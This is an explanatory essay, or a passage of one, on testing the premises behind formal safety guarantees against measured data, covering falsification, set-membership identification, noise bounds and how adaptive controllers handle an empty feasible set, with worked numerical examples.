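# Testing the assumptions behind AI safety guarantees against data

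## Guarantees as conditional claims, and what it takes to falsify a premise

A formal safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system meets a safety requirement if certain premises hold. Engineers prove such statements about vehicles, robots and other software-controlled machines, including those whose software contains a neural network. The requirement may be that a car always keeps a minimum distance from other objects. The premises are what the proof assumes, such as that the distance sensor is never wrong by more than a few centimetres, or that the car obeys a certain family of equations. Data from the real system sometimes show that a premise is false.

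*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes how proofs are usually produced in formal methods, the field of computer science that proves properties of systems. A verification tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and reports whether the property holds. If it doesn't, the tool typically supplies a counterexample, a run of the system in which the property fails. If it does, the result is proved only for the two models. Whether it carries over to a real car on a real road depends on how well the models match the car and the road. Seshia and colleagues point out that for rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables that a model of the environment would need.

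Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this dependence down for cyber-physical systems, machines in which software senses and acts on the physical world. Let m be the model, x the material from design time (training data, calibration logs), w the real system and e the conditions in which it runs. Then:

*If m and x satisfy Ĝ, and w, e, m and x together satisfy A, then w and e satisfy G.*

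Ĝ is the property that the engineers proved about the model, G is the corresponding property of the deployed machine, and A stands for the premises. Under the theorem, requirement S holds if A holds, but whether A holds must be settled separately. Li and colleagues also call an assumption a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold. An assumption is necessary for trusting the proof, but not for the machine to behave as required. In their formula, A is sufficient for G, so if A fails, G may or may not hold.

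Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and collected 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees. They excluded statements such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably", because nothing would count as a violation of them. Assumptions about models were the most common, and assumptions about sensing were often underspecified. Four kinds of premise matter most for what follows. A noise bound limits the size of measurement error or disturbance. A model class is a family of models assumed to contain the true system. A smoothness limit, most often a Lipschitz constant, caps how fast a function's value can change as its input changes. A sampling assumption concerns where the data come from, and usually states that conditions in operation follow the same distribution as the training and calibration data.

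### One function, two premises

A small example carries most of the logic. Let f(x) be the safety margin of a machine when its dial stands at x. The requirement is that f(x) stays above 0. Nobody knows f, but an engineer assumes two things about it and about the instrument that measures it:

- the slope of f is at most 1, so that f(x) and f(y) never differ by more than the distance between x and y;
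- the noise is at most 0.1, so that a reading never differs from the true value by more than that.

The engineer takes one measurement, at x = 0, and it reads 1. The noise bound implies that f(0) is at least 0.9, and the slope limit implies that moving the dial a distance |x| from 0 lowers the margin by at most |x|. So f(x) ≥ 0.9 − |x|, and the proof certifies every setting with |x| < 0.9, where this bound is positive.

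Now suppose that the true function is f(x) = 1.1 − 2|x|, which has a slope of magnitude 2. The true value at 0 is 1.1, so the reading of 1 contained an error of 0.1, which the noise bound allows. The margin reaches 0 at x = 0.55, and every setting between 0.55 and 0.9 is certified but unsafe. At x = 0.8, the certified margin is at least 0.1, but the real margin is −0.5. The derivation is valid, but its premise about the slope is false. The reading at 0 could not have revealed this, because a single reading carries no information about slope.

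A second reading might contradict the premises. Under them, two readings taken a distance d apart can differ by up to d + 0.2, because the function can change by up to d and the readings can each be off by up to 0.1 in opposite directions. If the engineer measures at x = 0.2 and reads 0.7, the gap from the first reading is 0.3. The premises allow 0.4, so there is no contradiction. If the engineer instead measures at x = 0.5 and reads 0.2, the gap is 0.8 and the premises allow only 0.7, so no function with a slope of at most 1, measured with errors of at most 0.1, could produce both readings.

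Both second readings fit the same true function f, and the slope premise is equally false in both cases. Only the distance differs. With a first reading of 1, a measurement at 0.2 or nearer could not have produced a contradiction under any error the noise bound permits, while a measurement beyond 0.4 would always have produced one. The margin stays positive up to 0.55, so a measurement between 0.4 and 0.55 would have been safe and certain to reveal that the premise was false. The engineer did not know f and so could not tell where this range lay.

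### Falsified and unfalsified

Data falsify a premise, or a set of premises, when no possible explanation of the recorded data satisfies it. If at least one explanation does, the premise or set is unfalsified. In the example, an explanation is a function and a list of measurement errors that together reproduce every reading exactly. The function 1 − |x|, with errors of 0 and −0.1, explains the readings of 1 at x = 0 and 0.7 at x = 0.2. This explanation satisfies both premises, so they are unfalsified, even though 1 − |x| is not the true function.

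Hühnerbein, Wehbeh and Kerrigan (2025), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Uncertainty Model Unfalsification*, give the same definition for systems that evolve over time. A model is unfalsified by a set of input and output data if and only if some permitted choice of parameters and some permitted sequence of disturbances together bring every prediction error to zero. This is stricter than ordinary curve fitting, which finds the closest model and accepts any remaining mismatch, because here noise within the permitted bound must account for all of the mismatch. It is also more lenient, because one permitted explanation is enough, however contrived. The unfalsified models make up the feasible set, and if that set is empty, the data falsify the premises jointly.

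Several everyday words are close in meaning to "unfalsified" but stronger. "Validated" is the most troublesome, because part of the engineering literature uses it as a technical term for "unfalsified", while a reader who takes it in its ordinary sense will think that somebody has confirmed the assumption. Milanese and Novara (2004), in *Set Membership identification of nonlinear systems*, work with a slope limit and a noise bound like those of the example, and say that one can only check whether the data invalidate the assumptions. They then follow custom in calling assumptions "validated" when the feasible set is not empty, but add that future data may still invalidate them. Novara and Milanese (2014), in *Control of nonlinear systems*, repeat the definition and use it to choose a slope limit. They find the smallest limit consistent with the data and suggest a slightly larger value as a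 reasonable estimate, which they then use to check whether a controller is stable. This may work well with plenty of data spread over the whole range of operation. It would work badly with the two readings at 0 and 0.2, because the smallest consistent limit is 0.5, a quarter of the true slope, and a guarantee based on that number would certify the dial out to 1.8.

Karl Popper gave the classic account of why observations can refute a law of nature but cannot prove it. A law is a universal statement about all places and times, so no finite list of observations implies it, but one observation that contradicts it is enough to deduce that it is false. A slope limit has the same form, since it covers every pair of settings on the dial. Given the noise bound, two readings can refute it, but even a million readings that agree with it leave uncountably many pairs unexamined, and the function may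 still drop steeply and recover between any two neighbouring tested settings.

Popper held further that there is no such thing as induction at all, a much more contentious thesis. The asymmetry does not need it.

Popper's remark about natural laws, that "the more they prohibit the more they say", also applies to premises. A slope limit of 1 rules out many pairs of readings and certifies the dial out to 0.9, while a limit of 5 rules out far fewer and certifies it only to 0.18. The claim that f has some finite slope limit rules out no set of readings at different settings and certifies nothing. An engineer who wants a wide guarantee from little data has to accept a premise with a real chance of being wrong, but that premise is also easier to test because it rules out more readings.

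A premise that the data have not falsified is not necessarily probable. The functions 1 − |x| and 1.1 − 2|x| both fit the readings at 0 and 0.2 with errors inside the noise bound, but the bound can't be used to tell which is more likely, because it separates possible errors from impossible ones without assigning weights to the possible ones. Ranking the functions would require a distribution for the noise and a prior weighting of functions, which are additional premises. Popper went further and denied that science should prize probable theories at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he argued a theory's content and its probability vary inversely, so a theory that has withstood severe tests is "corroborated" but never verified. An engineer who must decide whether to run a machine will probably still want a probability, which consistency with the data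 does not provide.

### Which premise is wrong

The contradiction at x = 0.5 showed that at least one of the engineer's premises is false, but not which one. If L is the slope limit and ε the noise bound, the two readings are compatible whenever 0.5 L + 2ε is at least 0.8. The engineer could therefore keep the noise bound at 0.1 and raise the slope limit to at least 1.2, or keep the slope limit at 1 and raise the noise bound to at least 0.15. The derivation also assumed, without stating it, that the dial really stood at 0.5 and that f stayed the same between the two measurements. Had the dial stood at 0.6, the gap would have been just within what the premises allow. Milanese and Novara account for input errors by letting their noise term cover them along with output errors, which is sensible, though the term then bounds a mixture of the two.

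The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that every test in physics is like this. A physicist relies on a whole group of hypotheses to derive a prediction, and even to read an instrument. When the prediction fails, at least one of the hypotheses is false, but the experiment does not show which. In one of Duhem's examples, from optics, Franz Neumann had assumed that the vibrations in polarised light run parallel to the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, a certain arrangement of beams should produce bands of light and dark. He found none and concluded that Neumann was wrong. Henri Poincaré then showed that one could keep Neumann's assumption by giving up another, about which kind of energy the intensity of light measures. This is like keeping the slope limit in the earlier example and changing the premise about measurement.

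Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and must infer the location of the illness from its effects on the whole body. He contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Engineers can examine some parts separately, for example by taking a sensor off the machine and testing it against known values on a bench. They can also take repeated readings at one setting. If f has not changed in between, two readings at x = 0.5 that differ by more than 0.2 contradict the noise bound, whether or not the slope limit holds. But repeated readings that agree do not show that the noise bound holds. Constant errors of +0.15 at x = 0 and −0.15 at x = 0.5 would violate the bound without making repeated readings disagree, and would explain the gap of 0.8 with a slope of 1.

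Longer distances also help, because noise then accounts for a smaller share of any gap. At x = 2 the true margin is −2.9, and an accurate reading there could be reconciled with the slope limit only by assuming errors of 0.95. But x = 2 is far inside the region where the machine is unsafe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that one can never be certain of having questioned the right hypothesis, but that repeated tests usually show which one is at fault. They may do so less often for a machine that nobody is allowed to run at its dangerous settings.

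The guarantee depends on which premise the engineer revises. If the engineer raises the instrument's noise bound to 0.15, the smallest value that restores consistency, the proof certifies settings up to 0.85. If the engineer instead raises the function's slope limit to 1.2, again the smallest value that works, the proof certifies settings up to 0.75. Either change removes the contradiction with the data, but both still certify unsafe settings, since the true margin is gone at 0.55. The readings at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 together give the right answer on that side of the dial only with a slope limit of 2, and the readings don't show that 2 is the right limit.

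Popper conceded that one can always escape a falsification by adding an auxiliary hypothesis or changing a definition after the fact, and he proposed a rule of method to exclude such escapes. The temptation is milder for guarantees, because widening a bound shrinks the certified region. But the region shrinks very little if the engineer widens the bound just enough to remove the contradiction. Fixing the numbers before the data arrive and investigating the cause of any contradiction is a better safeguard than relying on this shrinkage to deter the engineer.

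### A false premise and an unsafe system

A different machine has f(x) = 1 + 2|x|. The reading at 0 is 1, as before, but the reading at 0.5 is 2. The gap of 1 exceeds the 0.7 that the premises allow, so the data falsify them. Yet this machine's margin never falls below 1. If A implies S and A is false, S may still be true or false. The engineer has lost a proof, and with it a reason to believe the machine is safe, which is serious if there was no other reason. Li and colleagues say only that when assumptions fail, one should not trust the guarantees that rest on them.

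Here the alarm came from a premise stronger than the proof needed. The derivation used the slope limit only to rule out a fast fall. The weaker premise that the margin falls no faster than 1 per unit as the dial moves away from 0 would have certified the same region, and the data from the second machine do not contradict it. Similarly, Seshia and colleagues recommend that designers of AI systems look for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the requirement and that the system can monitor as it runs, ideally the weakest such assumptions. They add that designers may have to settle for stronger ones if the monitoring has to be efficient and the assumptions intelligible to a human operator, in which case some alarms will concern safe machines.

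If the proof is correct but the requirement fails inside the certified region, at least one premise is false. For the machine with f(x) = 1.1 − 2|x|, a reading of −0.2 at x = 0.7 would show such a failure, because with an error of at most 0.1 the true margin there is negative. An accident therefore also tests the premises, but it does so late, since the reading at x = 0.5 refuted the same premises while the margin was still 0.1.

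### The other meaning of "falsification"

Engineers who test cyber-physical systems use "falsification" in a different sense, to mean searching for inputs that make a system violate its requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) gives the standard formulation, which starts with a model of the system and a requirement in signal temporal logic, a language for stating how quantities should behave over time. The task is to find an initial condition and an input signal for which the model's trajectory violates the requirement. A numerical score measures how comfortably a trajectory meets the requirement, and a negative score means the trajectory is a counterexample. In the paper's running example, a benchmark model of a car with an automatic transmission, the car starts at rest and the search runs over throttle and brake signals. *D4+* (2025) describes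 the usual loop, which is to choose an input and a starting state, simulate the system, compute the score, and let an optimisation algorithm choose again. Falsification is attractive because formal proofs tend not to scale to large systems, and finding one counterexample may be easier than proving that there are none.

This search shares Popper's asymmetry, in that one counterexample refutes the requirement for that model but finding none proves nothing. However, it tests S, or more exactly the property Ĝ of the model, whereas the tests described above target A. It also needs no data from the real machine. Suppose the engineer builds a simulator of the dial with f(x) = 1 − |x|, which fits the readings at 0 and 0.2 and has a slope of 1. A search will soon find that the margin is negative at x = 1.2. The real machine fails at 0.6, but the search will find no failure inside the certified region,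 however good the optimiser and however long it runs, because the simulator has the slope premise built into it.

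## Set-membership identification: the models that the data leave standing

In the dial example, comparing two readings was enough to expose a contradiction. When a model has a fixed number of unknown coefficients, a computer can check an entire record at once. Engineers call this set-membership identification. It takes a model class, a noise bound and a series of measurements, and produces the feasible set, which is every model in the class that agrees with the measurements to within the noise bound. Most engineers who use it want the set so that they can design a controller that accounts for every model that might be true. The method also tests the premises as a by-product. Sometimes the set is empty, which means that the model class or the noise bound is wrong.

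### Strips and their intersection

Suppose that the output of a system at time t obeys

*yₜ = φₜ·θ + wₜ, with |wₜ| ≤ ε.*

Here φₜ is a list of p known numbers, such as recent inputs and outputs, θ is a list of p unknown constants, and φₜ·θ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The error is wₜ and the noise bound is ε. Such a model is linear in its parameters but need not be linear in the input, because φₜ may contain squares or other known functions of the input.

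Since the error is at most ε, one measurement confines θ to

*Sₜ = {θ : yₜ − ε ≤ φₜ·θ ≤ yₜ + ε}.*

With two parameters, Sₜ is a strip of the plane between two parallel lines. The larger the entries of φₜ, the narrower the strip. After N measurements the feasible set is the intersection

*Θ = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N,*

cut down further by any range that the engineer assumed for θ beforehand. As *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Bilinear Systems Identification under Bounded Noises* (2026) notes, Θ contains exactly the parameters that some permitted sequence of errors reconciles with the whole record. If the premises hold, the true θ lies in every strip and therefore in Θ, so an empty Θ falsifies them jointly, as with Novara and Milanese's sets of functions.

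Checking whether Θ is empty is a linear program, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. Each strip contributes two inequalities, and the solver looks for any θ that satisfies all 2N of them, so the objective can be zero. If no such θ exists, Θ is empty. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Uncertainty Sets of Linear Control Systems via Set Membership*, note that the number of constraints grows in proportion to the length of the record. However, an engineer can still trace a conflict to a handful of measurements, because Eduard Helly's theorem about convex sets implies that if N strips in p dimensions have no common point, then some p + 1 of them already have none.

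### Three measurements and an offset

Take a system whose output is supposed to be proportional to its input, y = θu + w, with a noise bound of 0.3. Three measurements give these ranges for θ:

| Input u | Output y | Values of θ that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 1.75 to 2.05 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 2.1 to 2.3 |

The first two measurements restrict θ to the interval from 1.8 to 2.05. The third requires θ to be at least 2.1, so the feasible set is empty. The second and third measurements are enough to show this, because the second implies that 2θ ≤ 4.1 and hence 6θ ≤ 12.3, while the third implies that 3θ ≥ 6.3 and hence 6θ ≥ 12.6.

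Adding a constant offset to the model gives y = θu + b + w. The line with θ = 2.25 and b = −0.425 misses the three readings by 0.275, −0.275 and 0.275, and no line has a smaller maximum error. Since 0.275 is below the noise bound of 0.3, the feasible set is no longer empty. It is a small triangle in the plane of θ and b, with corners at (2.2, −0.3), (2.25, −0.45) and (2.3, −0.5). The same data therefore no longer falsify the noise bound. They contradicted it only in combination with the premise that the output is proportional to the input.

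The engineer can also reconcile the proportional model with the data by raising the noise bound to 0.36, the smallest value that works, which leaves θ = 2.08 as the only possibility. Another option is to keep both the proportional model and the original noise bound but drop the assumption that θ is constant. A θ of 2.05 at the first two measurements and 2.1 at the third fits all the data, so a drift of 0.05 between measurements is enough.

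These repairs lead to different predictions about what the system will do next. Suppose the output, excluding measurement noise, must stay below 21.6 when the input is 10. The offset model predicts an output between 21.7 and 22.5, which violates the requirement. The proportional model with the wider noise bound predicts 20.8, and the drifting model predicts between 20.5 and 21.5 if the input of 10 comes next, so under either model the system meets the requirement. An engineer who chooses whichever repair is most convenient can therefore prove the system safe even though another repair would prove it unsafe.

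### Bounded errors in place of probable ones

The approach grew out of control engineering. In 1968 Fred Schweppe published a method for tracking the state of a system whose errors were "unknown but bounded", and Dimitri Bertsekas developed set-based descriptions of uncertainty in 1971. Eli Fogel and Yih-Fang Huang applied the idea to unknown parameters in 1982. Lauricella and Fagiano (2020), in *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy*, explain that the approach is appealing because in many applications nobody knows the statistics of the noise, and sometimes no sensible statistical hypothesis is available. They add that most of this literature assumes a known noise bound, which can also be limiting.

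A list of parameters rarely describes a real machine completely. Kosut, Lau and Boyd (1992), in *Set-Membership Identification of Systems with Parametric and Nonparametric Uncertainty*, extended the method to models that also contain an uncertain part with no fixed list of parameters. Without disturbances, their set is certain to contain the true parameters. With random disturbances, a finite record can't guarantee this, and they prove only that the set contains the true parameters with probability one as the record grows without limit.

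If the noise is bounded, the method can be very efficient. Li, Yu and colleagues proved that for several common noise distributions the width of the feasible set shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of measurements. The error bound of least squares, the standard statistical method, shrinks only as 1/√T. In their simulations of a Boeing 747's flight dynamics, the feasible sets were also smaller than the 90% confidence regions from least squares. This rate requires a tight noise bound and noise that keeps coming close to it. If the bound is too generous, the set stops shrinking while it still covers a region around the true parameters, as *Online Coreset Selection for Learning Dynamic Systems* (2025) also finds. A loose bound also makes a false assumption elsewhere easier to miss.

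Noise with no hard limit, such as Gaussian noise, will sooner or later exceed any ε. For this case, Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Noise*, construct a set that contains the true parameters with high probability. Data that exclude every parameter may then be a strong reason to doubt the premises, but they no longer contradict them. If the premises give the set at least a 99% chance of containing the true parameters, an empty set means that either a premise is false or an event with a probability of at most 1% has occurred.

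### How an approximation hides an empty set

Each measurement can add two faces to the feasible set, and *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) points out that the exact set can become arbitrarily complex. A controller that must replan at every time step needs something simpler, so in practice engineers enclose the set in a shape of fixed complexity. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a box, which is a separate range for each parameter. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (Xu and Li, 2024) mentions ellipsoids and zonotopes, which are polytopes formed by adding line segments together. Others use polytopes with a fixed number of faces.

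In *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control*, Köhler, Andina and colleagues (2019) use a cube to enclose the parameter values that the data have not ruled out. At each step, their algorithm intersects the previous cube with the strips from a moving window of recent measurements, then solves 2p linear programs to find the smallest and largest remaining value of each of the p parameters. The widest of these ranges becomes the side length of the new cube, which the algorithm shifts if necessary to keep it inside the old one. A measurement that has left the window affects the result only through the cube.

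The enclosing shape contains the exact feasible set, so if the premises hold, it also contains the true model, and a controller can rely on it. It is a weaker test of the premises than the exact set, because the exact set can be empty when the enclosing shape is not. If the enclosing shape is empty, the exact set must be empty too, so the approximation causes no false alarms.

The three measurements show how, if we keep the offset model but suppose that the engineer had claimed a noise bound of 0.25. The data contradict this bound, because even the best line misses by 0.275. Suppose an algorithm processes the first two measurements, encloses the result in a box and discards the measurements. The box runs from 1.2 to 2.2 in θ and from −0.35 to 1.15 in b. The third measurement requires 3θ + b to lie between 6.35 and 6.85. The algorithm finds no conflict, because the box contains points that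 meet this requirement, such as θ = 2.2, b = 0, which predicts a reading of exactly 6.6. It then raises the lower end of the range for θ to about 1.73, so the set looks more precise than before. Yet θ = 2.2, b = 0 predicts 4.4 at u = 2, where the reading was 3.8, and no other point in the new box fits all three measurements either.

A window long enough to hold all three measurements would have revealed the conflict. The required length depends on the system, since a conflict among p parameters may involve p + 1 measurements that lie far apart in the record. But the check doesn't have to use the controller's approximation, which is there because the controller needs a simple shape at every step. The check needs only a yes or no answer, and a slower process could get one by running the exact linear program on the stored record. There is little reason not to do this for a model with constant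 parameters.

Other procedures ensure that the set of remaining models is never empty. *On multi-step prediction models for receding horizon control* (2018) widens the strips by an error bound estimated from the same data, and describes the resulting set as "non-empty by construction". This is a reasonable way to obtain a usable model, but because the strips widen to accommodate whatever the data contain, a non-empty set is no evidence for the premises.

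### Inputs that can produce a contradiction

Even an exact check on a long record can have almost no power. If every measurement of the offset model uses the input u = 2, all the strips are parallel, and the feasible set extends to infinity. *On multi-step prediction models for receding horizon control* gives data from a system in steady state as a typical cause of such unbounded sets. Like repeated readings at one setting of the dial, these data can still contradict the noise bound, but they cannot test whether the relation is a straight line. Adding a second input value does not make that test possible, since a line passes through any two points.

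With the inputs 1, 2 and 3, the feasible set of the offset model is empty exactly when |y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃| exceeds 4ε. In the example this quantity is 1.1 and the threshold is 1.2, so the data are only narrowly consistent with the premises. An extra term cu² in the true relation would add 2c to y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃. With inputs of 1.9, 2 and 2.1 it would add only 0.02c, so the curvature would have to be a hundred times greater to have the same effect.

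The usual condition for informative data is persistent excitation, which requires the inputs and states to vary in every direction over each stretch of time. Xu and Li note that this is often hard to ensure while also meeting other control objectives. A good controller holds the system near a set point, where the data are least informative. One remedy is to add a small random signal to the controller's commands, which produces enough variation with high probability.

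Experimenters can also plan the experiment to keep the set of consistent models small. In *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification*, Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel (2026) study systems of the form x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t), where x is the state, u is the input, A and B are unknown matrices, and the size of w is at most ε. They use a matrix in which each column holds the state and input recorded at one time step. Its smallest singular value, σ, measures how strongly the experiment excited the least excited direction. The set of pairs (A, B) consistent with T steps of data is bounded if and only if σ is above zero, so an experiment that never excites some direction leaves the set unbounded, however long it runs. When σ is above zero, the set's radius is at most √T·ε/σ.

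Since σ depends on the unknown system, Shakouri and colleagues look for "universal" inputs, which give the desired accuracy for every system that the prior knowledge allows. In one example, A and B are single numbers with |A| ≤ |B| ≤ 1, and the aim is to locate the pair to within a radius of 1. It is enough to apply an input of zero, then one of at least 8.86ε, then zero again. Either the data locate the pair to within that radius, or they exclude every pair with |B| above about 0.71, and the remaining pairs already fit within the radius. The second outcome is an emptiness check on part of the prior set, and it locates the true pair only if the prior set contained it. If the data excluded the remaining pairs as well, the prior knowledge or the noise bound would be false.

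Strong prior knowledge can reduce the amount of data needed. For a network of 1,000 identical subsystems, with 3,000 states and 2,000 inputs in total, Shakouri and colleagues calculate that 11 samples suffice, against at least 6,005,000 for an earlier method that assumes only that inputs can steer the system to any state. Their method needs fewer samples because it assumes that the subsystems are separate and identical, so five unknown numbers describe them all. This assumption is also easy to contradict, because those five numbers must account for 33,000 recorded values to within the noise bound. An arbitrary linear network would agree with almost any record of that length, because the equation for each state would have 5,000 free coefficients and only 11 samples to fit.

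Shakouri and colleagues take the premises as true and choose inputs that make the feasible set small. An experiment to test the premises should instead use inputs for which rival explanations predict different readings. In the three-point example, the offset model with a noise bound of 0.3 allows readings between 21.4 and 22.8 at u = 10, while the proportional model with a bound of 0.36 allows only 20.44 to 21.16, so one measurement there is certain to eliminate at least one of them. The drifting model allows 20.2 to 21.8, which overlaps both ranges, so the same reading might fit it and one of the other two. An input of 10 may also be unsafe, or so far from the tested range that none of the models applies. Shakouri and colleagues leave to future work the design of experiments that keep the system within safety limits.

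### What controllers do when the set is empty

Feasible sets are common in adaptive versions of model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. A robust adaptive version makes plans that satisfy the safety constraints for every model in the current set, and updates the set as data arrive. *Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) simulates a system that has to pass between obstacles. With the initial set, the controller could not plan a safe path through the smaller of two gaps. After one update reduced the size of the set by 42%, the controller could plan a path through that gap.

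The narrower path is safe only if the noise bound holds. If an error exceeds ε, the resulting strip can miss the true parameters, and the intersection may shrink because of that mistake. In the three-point example, suppose the proportional model is right, the true θ is 2.08 and the errors reach 0.36. After two measurements, the feasible set runs from 1.8 to 2.05. It is less than half as long as the first interval and already excludes the true θ. A controller would treat the smaller set as an improvement until the third measurement arrived.

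Many published designs don't specify what to do if the set becomes empty. Köhler and colleagues prove that their sets always contain the true parameters, provided that the disturbance stays within its bound and the first cube contains them. Their algorithm has no step for an empty set because none is needed under these premises. If the set did become empty, the 2p linear programs would have no solutions, and the outcome would depend on how a programmer had handled the solver's error. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) likewise uses its noise premise to show that its sets are non-empty, and *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) concludes that its sets are non-empty at all times. Such theorems rule out an empty set only for systems that satisfy their premises.

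Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2017), in *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems*, address the case of an empty set. They allow the parameters to drift at a limited rate and widen each strip as it ages. They write that if the linear program has no solution, the data have invalidated the initial assumptions. They suggest that a sudden change in the system is a likely cause, that the algorithm could restart from the original range of parameters, and that an empty set could be used to detect faults.

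Whether restarting helps depends on which assumption failed. Suppose θ jumped from 2.0 to 2.2 between the second and third measurements. Restarting from the third measurement gives the interval from 2.1 to 2.3, which contains the new value. If θ was instead 2.08 throughout and the noise bound was false, restarting gives the same interval, which excludes the true value, but the alarm stops because the set is no longer empty. Repeated alarms would suggest that a sudden change was not the explanation.

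A few bad readings may also make a noise bound false. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025), which describes a robot safety controller, requires a bound that holds at every recorded point, so one faulty reading violates the premise. A more tolerant method keeps every parameter that disagrees with at most q measurements. With q = 1, the proportional model keeps the values from 1.8 to 2.05 and from 2.1 to 2.3. This replaces the premise that no error exceeds 0.3 with the premise that at most one does. The method still excludes 2.08, for which two errors exceed 0.3.

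Programmers also need to distinguish an empty set from a valid set that makes the planning problem unsolvable. The controller in *Adaptive Tube MPC* (2026) returns to its previous estimates when it can't solve the planning problem with an updated set, which is sensible if that set is valid. If the software did the same with an empty set, it would keep using the interval from 1.8 to 2.05 after the third measurement had refuted it, and would discard the only evidence that a premise was false.

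Restarting from the original range avoids this, but the larger set may require more room than the system now has. A system that has already entered the smaller gap between the obstacles, relying on a set 42% smaller, may have no plan from there that is safe for all the models it has just readmitted.

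## Noise bounds: the smallest disturbance that explains the data

An emptiness check gives a yes or no answer for one noise bound, which somebody had to choose beforehand. The same record can also supply a number, the smallest noise bound under which at least one model in the class fits the data. For a model that is linear in its parameters, this number after N measurements is

*m_N = min over θ of ( max over t ≤ N of |yₜ − φₜ·θ| ).*

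The maximum is the largest error that a given θ leaves anywhere in the record, and m_N is the smallest value of that error over all θ. Li, Yu and colleagues note that a linear program can compute m_N. The feasible set is empty exactly when the noise bound is below m_N, so m_N is enough to determine whether any given bound leaves a feasible θ.

The three earlier measurements have inputs 1, 2 and 3 and outputs 2.1, 3.8 and 6.6. For the model y = θu + w, m is 0 after the first measurement, because θ = 2.1 fits it exactly. It rises to 0.13 after the second and 0.36 after the third, when the best θ is 2.08 and the model misses the readings at inputs 2 and 3 by 0.36 in opposite directions. Adding an offset to the model changes the sequence to 0, 0, 0.275. Adding a squared term as well changes it to 0, 0, 0, because three coefficients can fit any three readings. So m measures noise only relative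 to a model class, and it can be small for noisy data if the class is flexible.

The number can only grow as data arrive. For any fixed θ, the largest error over N + 1 measurements is at least the largest over the first N, because the longer list contains the shorter one. This holds for every θ, so it also holds for the minimum over θ. If the class contains the true system, then the errors at the true θ are the actual noise, and

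*m_N ≤ max over t ≤ N of |wₜ| ≤ ε₀,*

where ε₀ is the smallest bound that the noise always respects. So m_N is a lower bound on the bound that the guarantee needs, however long the record.

The estimate of 0.36 falls short of the true noise bound for two reasons. Suppose the true θ is 2 and the noise can reach 0.7. The three errors were then 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6, so the largest is still 0.1 below the limit. The remaining 0.24 of the gap arises because θ = 2.08 fits the readings better than the true value does, so some of the noise is counted as signal. Li, Yu and colleagues bound this second part by the width of the feasible set times the largest size of the states and inputs.

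### Optimistic and pessimistic bounds

In many systems the disturbance acts on a state that nobody measures directly, and several disturbance sequences could explain the same record. Hühnerbein and colleagues pose two problems for this case. Let Ω(θ) be the set of all disturbance sequences W = (w₀, …, w_{N−1}) with which the model with parameters θ reproduces the data exactly. Let B(γ) be a region of permitted disturbances, such as a ball of radius γ, and let r(γ) be its size. The optimistic problem looks for the smallest region that contains at least one explanation:

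*minimise r(γ) over θ, γ and W, subject to W ∈ Ω(θ) and every wₖ ∈ B(γ).*

The pessimistic problem looks for the smallest region that contains all of them:

*minimise r(γ) over θ and γ, subject to every wₖ ∈ B(γ) for every W ∈ Ω(θ).*

For example, suppose the proportional model is y = θu + w + v, where the disturbance w has unknown size and the sensor error v is at most 0.1. If the error always shifts the reading in the same direction as the disturbance, a disturbance of 0.26 is enough to explain the three readings. If it always shifts the reading in the opposite direction, the disturbance could have been as large as 0.46, even at the most favourable θ. With an exact sensor, each θ allows only one disturbance sequence, and both values are 0.36.

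Hühnerbein and colleagues prove that the optimistic and pessimistic values agree if only one disturbance sequence can explain the data. Even if more than one can, the pessimistic value is at least the optimistic one, provided that both problems have unique solutions, the regions are convex, and the measure of size always increases when a region grows. The pessimistic problem may have no solution, because Ω(θ) can be unbounded. For linear models without measurement noise, whether it is unbounded depends on a matrix built from the model's equations. If the matrix is square and invertible, only one disturbance sequence can explain the data. In many practical cases there are fewer independent equations than unknowns, so disturbances of any size could have cancelled one another out.

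The experiment applied both methods to simulated data from a pendulum on a cart, using a linear model, so the "disturbance" was the error from approximating a nonlinear system with a linear one. The optimistic value rose steadily with more data, as the proof requires. The pessimistic value stayed above it but went both up and down. New data can lower the pessimistic value by ruling out disturbance sequences that were possible before, but each new time step also adds a disturbance to cover, which can raise it.

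Hühnerbein and colleagues suggest taking the pessimistic value as a loose upper bound. This is reasonable for disturbances during the record if the parameters are known, but if they aren't, minimising over θ can make the value too small. In the example with the sensor error, if θ is really 2, the disturbance at the third measurement was between 0.5 and 0.7, above the pessimistic value of 0.46. Neither value limits disturbances after the record ends. For example, the linear model's error would grow if the pendulum later swung further than it did during the experiment.

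### A bound that is too low or too high

The noise bound decides what an engineer can prove. Keep the proportional model and the requirement that the output, excluding noise, must stay below 21.6 at an input of 10:

| Assumed noise bound | Values of θ that fit | Predicted output at u = 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | none | none | premises falsified |
| 0.36 | 2.08 | 20.8 | certified |
| 0.50 | 2.03 to 2.15 | 20.3 to 21.5 | certified |
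| 0.60 | 2.00 to 2.20 | 20.0 to 22.0 | not certified |
| 1.00 | 1.87 to 2.40 | 18.7 to 24.0 | not certified |
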